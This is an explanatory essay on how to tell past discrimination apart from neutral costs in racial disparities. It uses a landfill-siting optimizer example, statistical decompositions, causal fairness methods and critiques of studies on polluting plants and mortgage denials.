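Y_B − Y_W = (X_B − X_W) × b_W + (a_B − a_W) + X_B × (b_B − b_W)

Y is the share of plots that planners pick, X is the share with a low price, a is the chance that planners pick a high-priced plot, and b is how much a low price raises that chance. The subscripts B and W mark Black and white neighbourhoods. The term (X_B − X_W) × b_W is the "explained" part, the gap that would exist if planners treated every plot as they treat plots in white neighbourhoods. The rest of the gap is the "unexplained" part.

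In the table, a is 0.05 and b is 0.15 for both groups. The explained part is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.15 = 0.09, which is the whole gap.

If planners instead picked 25% of the low-priced plots in Black neighbourhoods, those neighbourhoods would get 21 facilities and the gap would be 13 points. Under the formula, 9 of those points are explained and 4 are unexplained. But an analyst could equally base the calculation on how planners treat plots in Black neighbourhoods. The explained part is then 0.6 × 0.20, or 12 points, and only 1 point is unexplained. Both splits are correct. Black neighbourhoods would get 4 fewer facilities if planners treated their plots like those in white neighbourhoods, and white neighbourhoods would get 1 more if planners treated their plots like those in Black neighbourhoods. A report that gives only one of these figures should say which it is.

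The unexplained part of a disparity includes any differences that nobody recorded, such as the rail yards, along with any discrimination. Costs inherited from past discrimination can fall in the explained part, as in the second history of the 200 plots. It is therefore a mistake to treat the unexplained part as the amount of discrimination and the explained part as innocent, as people often do. Clay and colleagues' division of the power plant gap is ambiguous in the same way, because earlier discrimination may have determined where railways and factories were built.

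### What the Texas plants show

Researchers often cite Wolverton (2009), *Effects of Socio-Economic and Input-Related Factors on Polluting Plants' Location Decisions*, on whether cost explains racial disparities in where polluting plants are located. Ann Wolverton, an economist at the Environmental Protection Agency, studied 361 Texas plants on the Toxics Release Inventory that opened between 1976 and 1993. She compared the census tract each company chose with 49 others drawn at random. Her 2008 working paper gives the full results. The table shows how the share of nonwhite residents predicted a plant's location.

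| Comparison | Coefficient on nonwhite share | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All plants of any age, 1990 population | 0.44 to 0.59, significant | not given |
| Plants opened after 1975, population at siting, no input costs | −0.28, not significant | 0.29 |
| The same plants, with input costs | 0.52, not significant | 0.33 |

The input costs include house values, wages, distance to a railway and the number of older polluting plants in the tract. In a second paper, *The Role of Demographic and Cost-Related Factors in Determining Where Plants Locate*, which compares Dallas and Houston, Wolverton (2009) summarizes the result by saying that such factors "render race variables insignificant". The table doesn't support this, because race was already insignificant before the costs were added, and adding them moved its coefficient from slightly negative to clearly positive.

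The Texas plants in Wolverton's study went to slightly whiter places. Tracts that received a plant between 1976 and 1985 were 20% nonwhite on average, against 23% for other tracts, and the figures for later plants were 26% and 30%. There was therefore no disparity against nonwhite residents at siting for cost to explain. Later papers disagree about what Wolverton found. Banzhaf and colleagues write that companies do tend to choose areas with more minority residents, and cite Wolverton as evidence that economic factors account for most of this. Clay and colleagues list the same article among studies that found disproportionate siting.

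Race may have mattered when Wolverton used 1990 figures because people moved after the plants opened. But the 1990 comparison also covers older plants, and about 990 of the plants with known opening dates opened before 1976. Wolverton had no suitable census data for these plants and left them out of the siting analysis. If companies in the 1950s favoured minority neighbourhoods, this study could not have detected it.

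In the final model, a nonwhite share ten percentage points higher went with about 5% higher odds of getting a plant. The margin of error runs from about 1% lower to 12% higher, so the result doesn't prove that the disparity is zero. One of the strongest predictors was the number of older plants. Tracts that got a plant between 1976 and 1985 already had 2.45 older ones on average, compared with 0.21 in other tracts. Wolverton suggests that this may reflect zoning. Where race influenced the zoning, as it did in Chicago, counting older plants as an ordinary cost would hide that influence.

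Wolverton cites a clearer example from 1996, when Kriesel, Centner and Keeler found that race and poverty stopped predicting exposure to toxic emissions once they controlled for land costs, labour costs and distance to an interstate highway. Past discrimination may have influenced land prices or the highway's route, so their result, like the table of 200 plots, could reflect either past discrimination or neutral costs.

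### Direct and indirect effects

Statisticians have a more exact way to describe what passes through a mediator. Let the cause be discrimination by lenders, with 1 meaning that it happened and 0 that it did not. M(1) and M(0) are the land prices that would result in each case. Y(1, M(0)) is the siting outcome if lenders discriminated but prices were what they would have been without it. The two effects are then:

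Direct effect = average of Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Indirect effect = average of Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In the second history, lenders' discrimination increases the number of low-priced plots in Black neighbourhoods from 50 to 80. Planners pick 17 sites there at the actual prices and would have picked 12.5 at the prices without discrimination, so the indirect effect is 4.5 points. The direct effect is zero because planners respond only to price.

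The explained part of the decomposition was 9 points, twice the indirect effect of 4.5, because it counts the whole difference in prices, while the indirect effect counts only the part caused by discrimination. Nobody observed M(0), the prices without discrimination, so the 4.5 depends on knowing how many plots would have been more expensive anyway.

When a cause acts through several mediators, researchers can study one path at a time. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines a path-specific effect as a comparison of two imagined cases in which the cause differs only along the chosen paths. Suppose redlining led a city to neglect some streets, and the neglect both lowered land prices and drove away the residents who used to organize protests. To isolate the path through price alone, an analyst would have to treat the same street as neglected when working out its price and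 as well kept when working out its protests. In general, no dataset of real streets, however large, can provide that combination.

### Which paths are acceptable?

A diagram shows how race influences a decision, but analysts must judge which influences are wrong. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) gives them two labels for making that judgement explicit. One is the "resolving variable", which the protected attribute affects in a way the analyst accepts. The paper's example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than men overall. Women had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their chances were slightly better than men's. An analyst who treats choice of department as a resolving variable accepts the overall gap. Someone who thinks that earlier discouragement steered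 women away from certain departments would not treat it as one.

Under the stricter of the two approaches, every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. Whether the landfill choice passes therefore depends entirely on whether the analyst counts the land price as a resolving variable. A city treasurer might count it because the city actually pays that price, while a resident of a redlined district might not. An analyst who controls for price in a regression and then reports that no disparity remains has treated price as resolving without saying so.

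Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that no test based only on the observed data can determine, in general, whether a prediction contains a path that nobody has accepted, because different causal diagrams can produce identical data.

The more permissive approach of Kilbertus and colleagues allows every path except those through a "proxy", an observable trait that the analyst has decided should not affect the outcome. A decision rule passes if setting the proxy to any value leaves its decisions unchanged. Suppose the forecast of delays at Site A uses the postcode and the number of recorded complaints, and adds a day for each complaint. Clerks in A's postcode fail to record ten complaints a year. If the city deletes the postcode, the forecast for A is still ten days too short. The method instead keeps the postcode and uses it to add ten days, which cancels the effect of the missing complaints.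 This works only if somebody knows that ten are missing. Deleting the postcode is enough when it has no influence on the other inputs.

Labelling variables can be too crude, because the land price reflects both distance and redlining. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) labels causal paths instead. It defines discrimination as the effect of a protected attribute along certain paths, then fits a model that keeps those effects small or zero. Silvia Chiappa proposed in 2019 that a system should correct the inputs that unfair paths have distorted and then decide as usual, which for a landfill would mean correcting the price. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) acknowledges that which paths are impermissible depends on ethical standards and on the setting, so somebody has to make that choice before applying the mathematics.

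### Experiments with a known history

Nobody can rerun the past to see what land prices would have been, but Bohren and colleagues studied hiring, where they could create part of the history themselves. They separate an employer's direct discrimination from systemic discrimination, which reaches the employer through applications that earlier discrimination has made unequal. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that this reverses the usual decomposition. Researchers normally treat the unexplained remainder as direct discrimination, but here they measure direct discrimination by experiment and the remainder is systemic.

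In one experiment, researchers sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms that an earlier study had found to discriminate heavily. Among applicants with no work experience, about 27% of those with distinctively white names got a callback, compared with about 14% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 13 percentage points. One previous job raised the callback rate by 10 points. Among applicants with experience, the racial gap was only 4 points.

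A study that compared only experienced applicants would report those 4 points but miss that fewer Black applicants had been able to get experience. To estimate the effect of this unequal access, the researchers counted vacancies in each town and asked hiring managers how often a callback leads to a job. They concluded that about half of the discrimination in the second round of hiring was systemic.

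The size of the systemic part depends on how many jobs people can apply for. If every callback led to a job, one application would give 27% of white applicants and 14% of Black applicants some experience, a gap of 13 points. After five applications each, about 80% and 54% would have experience, a gap of 26 points. After twenty, nearly everyone would, and the gap would fall to about 4 points. The researchers also found less systemic discrimination in places with very few or very many openings. Their "half" therefore applies to these firms and towns, and to a history with only two rounds. It excludes any discrimination in schools before the first application.

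Their second experiment is the most directly relevant to disparities that disappear. The researchers had a language model write recommendation letters for invented candidates who were identical except for a male or female name, and the wording of the letters differed. Real hiring managers then rated three sets of applications.

| Set | Name | Letter written for |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | A male candidate |
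| B | Female | A male candidate |
| C | Female | A female candidate |

Managers assigned set A wages 21% higher than set C and were substantially more likely to hire from it. The differences in wages and hiring between A and B, which had the same letters, were too small to distinguish from zero. An economist who controlled for the letters would find that the disparity disappeared. But the letters differed only because of the candidates' names, so discrimination caused all of the disparity that came through the letters. We know this only because the researchers held the earlier stage fixed, which siting researchers cannot do with the lending decisions of the 1930s.

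### A mortgage gap split 77 to 23

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) tries to make a similar split without an experiment, using data on 89,465 home loan applications in New York State in 2022. Lenders turned down 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Using a sample of 30,000 applications and adjusting for neighbourhood, Rajamanickam estimates the gap at 7.9 percentage points and divides it as follows.

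| Part of the gap | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of race | 1.9 | 23% |
| Through debt relative to income | 2.4 | 31% |
| Through credit score | 1.6 | 20% |
| Through income | 1.4 | 18% |
| Through loan size relative to the home's value | 0.7 | 8% |

The four financial routes make up the 77% in the paper's summary, which describes those finances as "shaped by structural inequality". The method estimates the direct effect by giving Black and white applicants the same distribution of finances and comparing the denials that a statistical model predicts. It estimates the indirect effect as the change in predicted denials when Black applicants' finances are switched from the white distribution to their own.

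Both steps require the rate at which lenders would turn down Black applicants if they had a given set of finances. The method uses the denial rate of the Black applicants who really had those finances, which is valid only if nothing outside the data affects both finances and the chance of denial. Yet the paper's own diagram includes such causes, among them inherited wealth, wage discrimination and school quality, and an early proposition states that they break the standard assumptions. Rajamanickam instead assumes that race is unrelated to these hidden causes among people in similar neighbourhoods, a weaker assumption that is supposed to allow for them. But the proof then replaces what would happen to Black applicants in general with what did happen to those who had the finances in question, and the weaker assumption doesn't justify that replacement.

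Suppose lenders deny 20% of applicants with insecure jobs and 5% of those with secure jobs, and ignore debt. Everyone with an insecure job happens to have heavy debts, and nobody else does. The data record debts but not job security. If 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants have insecure jobs, lenders deny 14% of Black and 11% of white applicants. The method would attribute the whole gap of 3 percentage points to debt, although paying off everyone's debts would not change any decision.

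The direct effect is unreliable for the same reason as in the rail yard case. If discrimination has raised Black applicants' debts, a white applicant with the same debts is more likely than a Black applicant to have some other problem, such as insecure work, that the loan officer can see and the researcher can't. Comparing the two makes the lender look fairer than it is.

Rajamanickam nevertheless calls the 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. The direct effect is the difference between the denial rate applicants would face if they were Black and the rate they would face if they were white with the same finances. Rajamanickam argues in the proof that the first rate would be at least as high under the alternative definition of the effect, but the same argument raises the second rate too, so the difference could move either way. The estimate is also imprecise, with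 a margin of error from 0.1 to 3.6 points, or roughly 1% to 46% of the gap. By the paper's own check, an unrecorded factor associated with both race and denial by a risk ratio of 1.68 could account for the whole direct effect. Rajamanickam treats values well above 2 as reassuring.

Rajamanickam's study treats the income and minority share of the census tract as coming before race in the causal order, but nobody's race depends on the tract where they apply to buy a home. Black applicants' tracts were 58% minority on average, against 27% for white applicants, and that difference is partly a result of segregation. Adjusting for the tract variables therefore removes some of what the study set out to measure. Rajamanickam acknowledges this and expects that placing the tract variables after race would raise the indirect share, but reports no estimate.

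The study also infers credit scores, because the public records don't include them. It uses the interest rate if the lender approved the loan and the stated reason for refusal if not. A refusal for poor credit therefore creates a low score, which the model then uses to explain the refusal. This probably makes the credit score look more important than it is. Rajamanickam expects errors in these scores to make the estimated indirect effect too small, which would be true of random errors but not of errors that depend on the decision.

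The 77% figure shows only that about three-quarters of the gap is associated with differences in these financial measures, as the study constructed them. It does not estimate how far the gap would shrink if Black applicants had white applicants' finances, or show that past discrimination produced the differences. The study never compares the applicants' finances with what they would have been under fairer lending or hiring, so "shaped by structural inequality" is an assumption. The history of housing and credit makes that assumption plausible, but the figure would be the same if every difference in finances had a neutral cause.

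### Can race be a cause?

Lily Hu, a philosopher, and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a law professor, object to how these diagrams begin. An arrow from race to income implies that race is separate from its effects, so that an analyst could change race and see how income responds. They argue that being Black in America consists partly in how banks, schools and employers treat a person and in where that person's family could live, so an analyst cannot change someone's race and leave the rest of their life the same.

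The objection matters most for the direct effect. Rajamanickam's formula requires the finances that a Black applicant would have had if white. It isn't clear whether that person would have had the same parents, street and school. If all of those change too, the comparison is between two different people, but if none of them change, it leaves out much of what race means. Kilbertus and colleagues, who favour causal diagrams, concede that interventions on race are "notoriously difficult to conceptualize".

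They respond by intervening on something else, such as a name or a photograph. An employer can receive the same application under two names, as in the experiments by Bohren and colleagues, so nobody has to imagine a different person. For siting, they can treat a discriminatory policy as the cause. Officials adopted lending maps and zoning laws on particular dates, and could have adopted different ones. The question "What would this plot cost if banks had lent here on the same terms as elsewhere?" is hard to answer, but its meaning is clear. Researchers have tried to answer a question of this kind by comparing cities just above and below the population cut-off for the 1930s lending maps.

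The reply does not fully answer the objection. An analyst still needs an account of race to explain why a lending map counts as discriminatory and a flood map does not. Much of the harm also came from thousands of separate refusals by sellers, agents and landlords, which, unlike a policy, have no adoption date. And analyzing one policy captures only the effects of that policy. If a diagram begins with a lending map from the 1930s, a zoning law from the 1920s is part of the background, and any discount the law caused will count as neutral unless the analyst adds a separate arrow for it.

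## Can a cost be recalculated as if the discrimination had not happened?

An analyst can try replacing the land price, since controlling for it can't show how much of it comes from discrimination. This means estimating what Site A's land would have cost without the discrimination, then rerunning the optimizer with that figure to see whether it still picks A. The analyst first has to decide which inputs need replacing.

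### Would the evidence still be informative in a fairer world?

Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, propose a test for evidence that comes out of an unjust history. They start with two imaginary systems for sending out police patrols. One predicts where crimes will happen from past crime records. The other has cameras spread evenly across the city, and when someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers there. If violent crime is more common in minority neighbourhoods, both systems send more patrols there, so innocent residents face more mistaken stops and searches. Loi and colleagues still find the predictive system less fair.

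They argue that neither error rates nor the influence of race explains why the predictions seem less fair. The predictions would still seem less fair if police required stronger ones before sending a patrol, so that both systems made mistakes equally often. Race influences both systems, because both respond to a concentration of crime that segregation helped to produce.

Loi and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of evidence by what makes them informative. A camera would record a robbery in any society, but old crime records predict new crimes largely because crime stays in the same places, which they trace to redlining, segregation, neglected neighbourhoods, underfunded schools and poverty. Without that history, last year's crime map would be a poor guide to next year's. Evidence passes their test if it would still be informative about the outcome in a nearby possible world without the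 relevant injustice.

To apply the test, an analyst identifies the mechanism that links the evidence to the outcome and checks whether it is part of an injustice. If it is, the analyst imagines a similar world without the injustice and asks whether the evidence would still be linked to the outcome. Records of past thefts, for example, can pass the test in one place and fail it in another. They would pass at a busy railway station, since crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too.

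Loi and colleagues urge caution about using evidence that fails this test to impose a burden, but they count the failure as an extra reason to use the evidence to help people. For example, high crime figures that result from decades of neglect would be a good reason to install better street lights but a poor reason to carry out more searches.

### Land price, haul distance and flood risk

Site A's land price is evidence of what the city will have to pay. An ordinary sale links the price to the payment, and Loi and colleagues list supply and demand among the mechanisms that don't depend on injustice. In a world without redlining, the city could still learn what it had to spend from a seller's price. The land price therefore passes, even if redlining lowered it by $1.0m.

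In the closest example from Loi and colleagues, a scarce drug works less well in patients with type 2 diabetes, which is more common in marginalized communities partly because of injustice. The drug would work less well in those patients in any society, so an algorithm that rations it by diagnosis passes their test. They add that nobody can fix the problem when handing out the drug. The landfill case differs on that point, because the city can avoid site A by spending another $0.5m.

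The test therefore can't separate an inherited cost from a neutral one, because it shows whether a price would still guide spending but not whether the price would have been the same without the past discrimination.

The test is more useful for the forecast of short delays at A, which reflects years when officials overrode Black residents' objections. If officials still did this, the forecast would be accurate and would pass an accuracy check. It would still fail this test, because it would be wrong if officials listened to everyone equally.

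Haul distance would be a cost even without past discrimination, since a truck burns fuel on every mile in any society, but discrimination can still have affected part of the distance. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Housing Discrimination*, studied neighbourhoods around Minneapolis where developers had used racial covenants. They compared those built shortly before the 1948 ruling that ended enforcement with those built shortly after. Where the share of houses that predated the ruling was about 33 percentage points higher, interstate highways ended up about 53 metres further away, against an average distance of about a kilometre. They suggest that developers or residents influenced the routes. For a landfill's trucks, the difference is only about nine seconds of driving.

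Flood risk passes for the same reason as distance, and it too can partly result from past discrimination. *Long-term Effects of Redlining on Climate Risk Exposure* (Conzelmann, Salazar-Miranda and colleagues, 2023) compared properties within 100 metres of the borders on the 1930s lending maps in 202 cities. On a ten-point scale, flood risk was 0.1 points higher on the lower-graded side, a difference equal to 5.5% of the average. That side also had fewer trees and more paved ground, which the researchers interpret as a lack of investment.

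Part of that difference may be neutral. Land on the lower-graded side was 2.8 metres lower on average, which Conzelmann and colleagues dismiss as less than 2% of the average height above sea level. But flooding depends on a property's height above the nearest river or drain, so 2.8 metres could matter a great deal.

Even if redlining caused the whole 5.5%, the effect on the landfill decision would be small. If flooding takes $1.0m off A's price, and buyers reduce their offers in proportion to the risk score, about $0.05m of that reduction would come from redlining. If A were less prone to flooding, the city would also spend less keeping water out of the landfill, and that saving would offset some or all of the $0.05m.

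### The break-even discount

If discrimination lowered the price of A's land by a share d, the price without it would have been $4.0m ÷ (1 − d). With a 20% discount, the corrected price is $5.0m and A's total rises to $12.0m, so the optimizer picks B at $11.5m. With a 5% discount, the corrected price is $4.21m and the optimizer still picks A, at $11.21m.

The break-even discount is the smallest share by which past discrimination must have lowered a price for the optimizer's choice to change once the price is corrected. It depends only on the land price at A and on A's cost advantage:

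break-even discount = advantage ÷ (land price + advantage) = 0.5 ÷ (4.0 + 0.5) = 11.1%

At that discount, the land would have cost $4.5m without the discrimination, and the two sites would tie. The discount is 11.1% because it is a share of the $4.5m price, but the rise from $4m to $4.5m is 12.5%. Analysts who confuse the two percentages will misjudge cases close to a tie.

Government economists already do this kind of calculation. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, officials must calculate "switching values", the points at which their preferred option would stop being worthwhile. When they can't express a benefit in money, the guide tells them to work out how large it would have to be for the option to be worthwhile, and to explain whether that is likely, based on past evidence. A city could do the same for discrimination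 it can't measure.

The corrected price is only for comparing the sites and doesn't change what the city would actually pay at either.

A 12.5% rise in A's land cost would move the landfill to B, but so would a 7.1% rise in its transport cost. Someone who explained the decision by the smallest change that reverses it would therefore point to transport. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people may also challenge a decision on the basis of a larger change, if that change alters something that should not have counted and the decision's dependence on it is robust enough to justify a review. By that standard, residents near A could rely on a 20% land discount if they had good evidence for it, even though a smaller change in transport cost would have had the same effect.

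### What if Site B's price is wrong too?

The 11.1% holds only if A's price alone would have been different, but segregation may also have affected the price of land at B. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg found that house values in the 2010s were 3.1% to 4.4% higher where about a third more of the houses had been built under enforceable covenants. They can't tell how much of that premium comes from better houses and surroundings and how much from who moved in. If B's land carries the same premium, it would have cost between $5.75m and $5.82m without the covenants. The break-even discount at A would then be between 5.8% and 7.4%.

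Ending segregation could also have raised the price of B's land, because Black families would have been free to bid for homes nearby. The break-even discount changes quickly in both directions.

| B's land without segregation | Total at B | Break-even discount at A |
|---|---|---|
| 5% dearer | $11.8m | 16.7% |
| Unchanged | $11.5m | 11.1% |
| 5% cheaper | $11.2m | 4.8% |
| 8.3% cheaper | $11.0m | 0% |

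In the last row, the sites tie without any correction at A. If B's land would have been cheaper than in that row, the optimizer would pick B even if discrimination had never affected A's price.

The best estimates of past discrimination don't show which row applies. Most compare places on either side of a boundary, or places built before and after a date, so they measure only the difference between the two groups. Sood and Ehrman-Solberg warn that their local estimates can't identify the effect of covenants on the whole metropolitan area.

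Suppose a study finds that land in areas like A sells for 10% less than similar land in areas like B because of past lending. If the lending only lowered prices in areas like A, A's corrected land price is $4.44m, its total is $11.44m, and the optimizer still picks A. But buyers who couldn't get a loan in one area may have gone to the other and pushed up prices there. If that explains the whole gap, A's price is already right and B's land should cost $5.4m. B's total is then $10.9m, so the optimizer picks B, even though the measured gap is the same 10%.

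### When two causes share the result

Suppose lenders' discrimination lowered A's land price by 10%, and the delay forecast understates A's transport cost by $0.3m because the forecast is a proxy for race.

| Correction | Total at A | Total at B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00m | $11.50m | A |
| Land only | $11.44m | $11.50m | A |
| Transport only | $11.30m | $11.50m | A |
| Land and transport | $11.74m | $11.50m | B |

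A banker could truthfully say that the landfill would have gone to A even if banks had lent there, and the forecaster could say the same about the forecast. But if neither problem had existed, the landfill would have gone to B. An analyst who tests one cause at a time will wrongly conclude that neither made any difference.

An analyst can divide responsibility between land and transport in proportion to the dollar value of each correction, which gives land about 60% and transport 40%. Another method is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing winnings among players who cooperate. The analyst makes the corrections in every possible order and, each time, credits the one that changes the result. With two corrections, whichever comes second moves the landfill to B, so each gets half the credit.

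The Shapley value has attractive properties, such as giving equal shares to causes with identical effects, but it depends on how the analyst lists the causes. Suppose the land discount came half from lending and half from zoning, so that correcting either adds $0.22m. Correcting transport and one land cause adds $0.52m, which is enough to move the landfill, but correcting both land causes adds only $0.44m, which is not. The transport correction therefore changes the choice in four of the six possible orders. Its share rises from a half to two-thirds, and land's falls to a third, although nothing about the city or the prices has changed. Any such division is a convention, and a report that uses one should also give the totals for each combination of corrections.

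### Choosing the imagined world

Philosophers usually judge a claim about what would have happened by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that people can reasonably disagree about which worlds those are, and that whether the claim is true can depend on the choice. Its example is "If Nixon had pressed the button, then there would have been a nuclear holocaust." A world in which the button failed would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war, yet few people would say that a faulty button was the most likely result.

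For Site A, the world most similar to ours might be one in which a single bank started lending in the neighbourhood in 1990. A less similar world has no redlining anywhere from the 1930s onwards, and a third has no segregation at all. A's price could barely change in one of these worlds and change a lot in another.

*What Is Fairness?* (2022), a paper by computer scientists, proposes a "fictitious, normatively desired" world in which protected attributes such as race have no causal effects. Under the proposal, this world can only be approximated by adjusting real data. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann tested two ways to adjust the data. Both came close in simulations, where the researchers had generated the fair world themselves and could compare the results with it. They also reported good results on real mortgage data, but had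 no fair world to compare those with.

Leininger and colleagues' method assumes that nothing else in the data influences race. That is reasonable for a person applying for a loan but wrong for a neighbourhood, where cheap land attracts poorer residents. Suppose A's $4.0m is the median price for plots in Black neighbourhoods, and the median in white neighbourhoods is $6.0m. An adjustment that gives each plot the price at the same rank in the other group would value A's land at $6.0m, attributing the whole gap to race, including any part that comes from distance. Leininger and colleagues say their approach is justified if we presume that differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination and biased data, but a siting analyst needs to find out whether that is true.

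Land law already uses a narrower approach. When a public authority in England or Wales forces an owner to sell, the *No-scheme principle* (2017), part of the Land Compensation Act, requires valuers to disregard any rise or fall in the land's value caused by the authority's scheme. In the United States, the Federal Transit Administration's *Guide for Preparing an Appraisal Scope of Work* (2023) gives appraisers a similar instruction. A passage about the older English rule, on the legal database BAILII, describes the task as valuing the land in the "state of affairs which would have existed" without the scheme.

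The English rules specify much of the imagined world. Valuers must assume that the authority cancelled the scheme on the valuation date, that it had done nothing earlier for the sake of the scheme, and that no other public project would meet the same need. The last assumption matters for discrimination too, because one form of discrimination can replace another, as covenants replaced racial zoning. If an analyst removes only the federal lending maps from history, private lenders might still refuse the same neighbourhoods, and the estimated discount could be close to zero even though discrimination lowered the price. To measure the effect of discrimination by lenders, the analyst has to assume that no other kind of refusal took the maps' place.

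Courts have found it hard to decide what to disregard even when it is a single construction project. Turney's *What is “the scheme”?* summarizes a 2004 judgment in which Lord Nicholls called this difficulty notorious. A large development can take decades, and it may be impossible to say whether its phases are one scheme or several. He warned against valuations that are "unreal or virtually impossible" and advised defining the scheme narrowly when in doubt. The warning applies more strongly to discrimination, which went on for longer and has no planning documents to define it. But the advice isn't neutral here, because removing fewer practices from history will usually produce a smaller correction, which in this example favours leaving the landfill at A.

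*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) recommends that the people involved agree on a causal model. Once they agree, it treats whether the model is true as secondary. It also acknowledges that other models could describe the same data, which would leave several competing counterfactual worlds. Agreement can settle which question to answer, such as whether to count zoning as well as lending, but it can't establish what land at A would have sold for without the discrimination.

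A more basic objection is that Site A's neighbourhood would not exist in its present form without segregation. If every neighbourhood were 25% Black, like the invented city as a whole, a landfill at either site would burden 250 Black residents out of 1,000, and there would be no racial disparity even if the optimizer still picked A. Recalculating the price therefore shows only whether the optimizer would have chosen the same land.

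Loi and colleagues consider a similar objection, that removing redlining or segregation would change everything else too. They reply that many mechanisms, such as a camera's optics, work independently of injustice, and that reasonable confidence about the imagined world is enough. This reply is convincing for yes-or-no questions, such as whether eyewitnesses would still report suspects in a just society. It helps much less with a land price, because the analyst needs a number that depends on where everyone in the city would have lived and worked.

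### When a rough range is enough

A rough estimate can still settle some cases. The evidence on house prices suggested testing discounts from 3% to 25%. Suppose the land prices stay at $4.0m and $6.0m, but B's transport cost varies, making A's advantage larger or smaller than $0.5m.

| A's cost advantage | Break-even discount | Choice for discounts of 3% to 25% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.1m | 2.4% | B throughout |
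| $0.5m | 11.1% | Depends on the discount |
| $1.0m | 20.0% | Depends on the discount |
| $1.5m | 27.3% | A throughout |

Every discount in the range moves the landfill to B if A's advantage is below about $0.12m, and none does if it is above about $1.33m. The exact discount doesn't matter in those cases, but in the original example the break-even falls well inside the range, so the estimates can't determine where the landfill would go.

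Uncertainty about B's land price leaves fewer clear cases. If B's land could have cost anywhere from 5% less to 5% more without segregation, A is certain to remain the cheaper site only if its advantage exceeds about $1.63m. Even the smallest advantage might survive, because removing a 3% discount would add only $0.12m to A's cost, while a 5% higher land price would add $0.30m to B's.

The range itself can also be wrong. Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, examines break-even analysis in American regulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had recommended it for harms that are hard to value, and thought it most helpful when officials can identify an upper or lower limit. Farber replies that officials who can't make a reliable central estimate may not be able to set reliable limits either. They may ignore evidence against their own view or leave out unlikely but extreme possibilities, and the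 method's simplicity can make the limits look more reliable than they are.

The same could happen with the landfill. An official who wants to build at A could stop the range at 10%, just below the break-even, and report that the choice holds under every correction. An opponent could start the range at 12% and report that the choice fails under every correction. The city can make this harder if, before anyone calculates the break-even discount, it publishes the range, the reasons for its limits and the list of prices that may change.

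## What can be learned by rerunning the optimizer itself?

Mohai and Saha knew where 319 hazardous waste facilities went, but they couldn't have the companies choose again with different land prices. An analyst with access to the city's optimizer can rerun the choice as often as necessary. The same inputs always produce the same answer, so if the analyst changes only one input and the landfill moves, that change caused the move.

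### Changing one input at a time

Suppose again that the delay forecast makes transport at Site A look $0.3m cheaper than it is. Four changes to the inputs give these results.

| Change | Total at A | Total at B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $11.0m | $11.5m | A |
| Delete land prices | $7.0m | $5.5m | B |
| Delete transport costs | $4.0m | $6.0m | A |
| Replace A's forecast delays with measured ones | $11.3m | $11.5m | A |
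| Raise A's land price to $4.6m | $11.6m | $11.5m | B |

Deleting the land prices moves the landfill to B but doesn't show why A's land is cheap. Deletion is more informative when the choice stays the same. If the landfill still goes to A after the analyst deletes the postcode from the delay forecast, that rules out proxy use through the postcode alone. But if the forecast also uses the number of past permit disputes, either input may make up for the loss of the other, so the analyst should also delete both together.

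Replacing an estimate with a measured cost is a better test for proxy use. If the landfill still goes to A after every estimate in the calculation has been replaced with a sound measurement, proxy use in the estimates can't explain the choice. Inherited or neutral costs still could, because both are real costs that accurate measurement would include.

Varying a price can sometimes rule out an inherited cost as the reason for the choice. If no plausible correction to A's land price moves the landfill, past discrimination in that price didn't decide where it went. With two sites, the break-even formula shows how large a correction would be needed. A large optimizer with thousands of sites and many constraints has no such formula, so the analyst has to raise the price in small steps and rerun the optimizer each time.

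The analyst should record who lives near the chosen site at each step. Suppose a third site, D, costs $11.2m and lies in a neighbourhood that is 65% Black. A $0.3m rise in A's land price would then move the landfill to D instead of B, and the burden would still fall on a mostly Black neighbourhood.

A rerun can also include made-up sites, which helps when race and another input always go together in the real data. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use a German credit dataset in which no applicant for a car loan was a single woman. One lender could approve all car loan applicants who are single, and another only those who are single men. Both would make the same decision about every real applicant, although only the second uses gender. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair of rules always exists when one input is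 a proxy for another under their definition.

Past decisions can't show which rule a lender uses, but an analyst who can run the rule can test it on an invented applicant, such as a single woman who wants a car. For the landfill, the analyst can copy Site A's measured costs and give the copy a postcode from a mostly white neighbourhood. If the forecast total changes, the postcode has an effect that the measured costs don't explain. That is a reason to suspect proxy use, although postcodes also carry information about roads and traffic. If no postcode changes the total, the analyst can rule out proxy use through the postcode. The test is less reliable for forecasting models trained on data, which can give odd results for combinations missing from that data.

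### Options that cost almost as much

Site B costs 4.5% more than Site A, which makes it a near-optimal alternative, an option that costs close to the minimum but may distribute burdens differently. To find such options, the analyst runs the optimizer once to get the lowest cost and sets a limit slightly above it. The analyst then reruns the optimizer with a different objective, such as exposing as few people as possible, while keeping the total cost under the limit. B qualifies if the limit is 5% above the minimum, but not if it is 4%.

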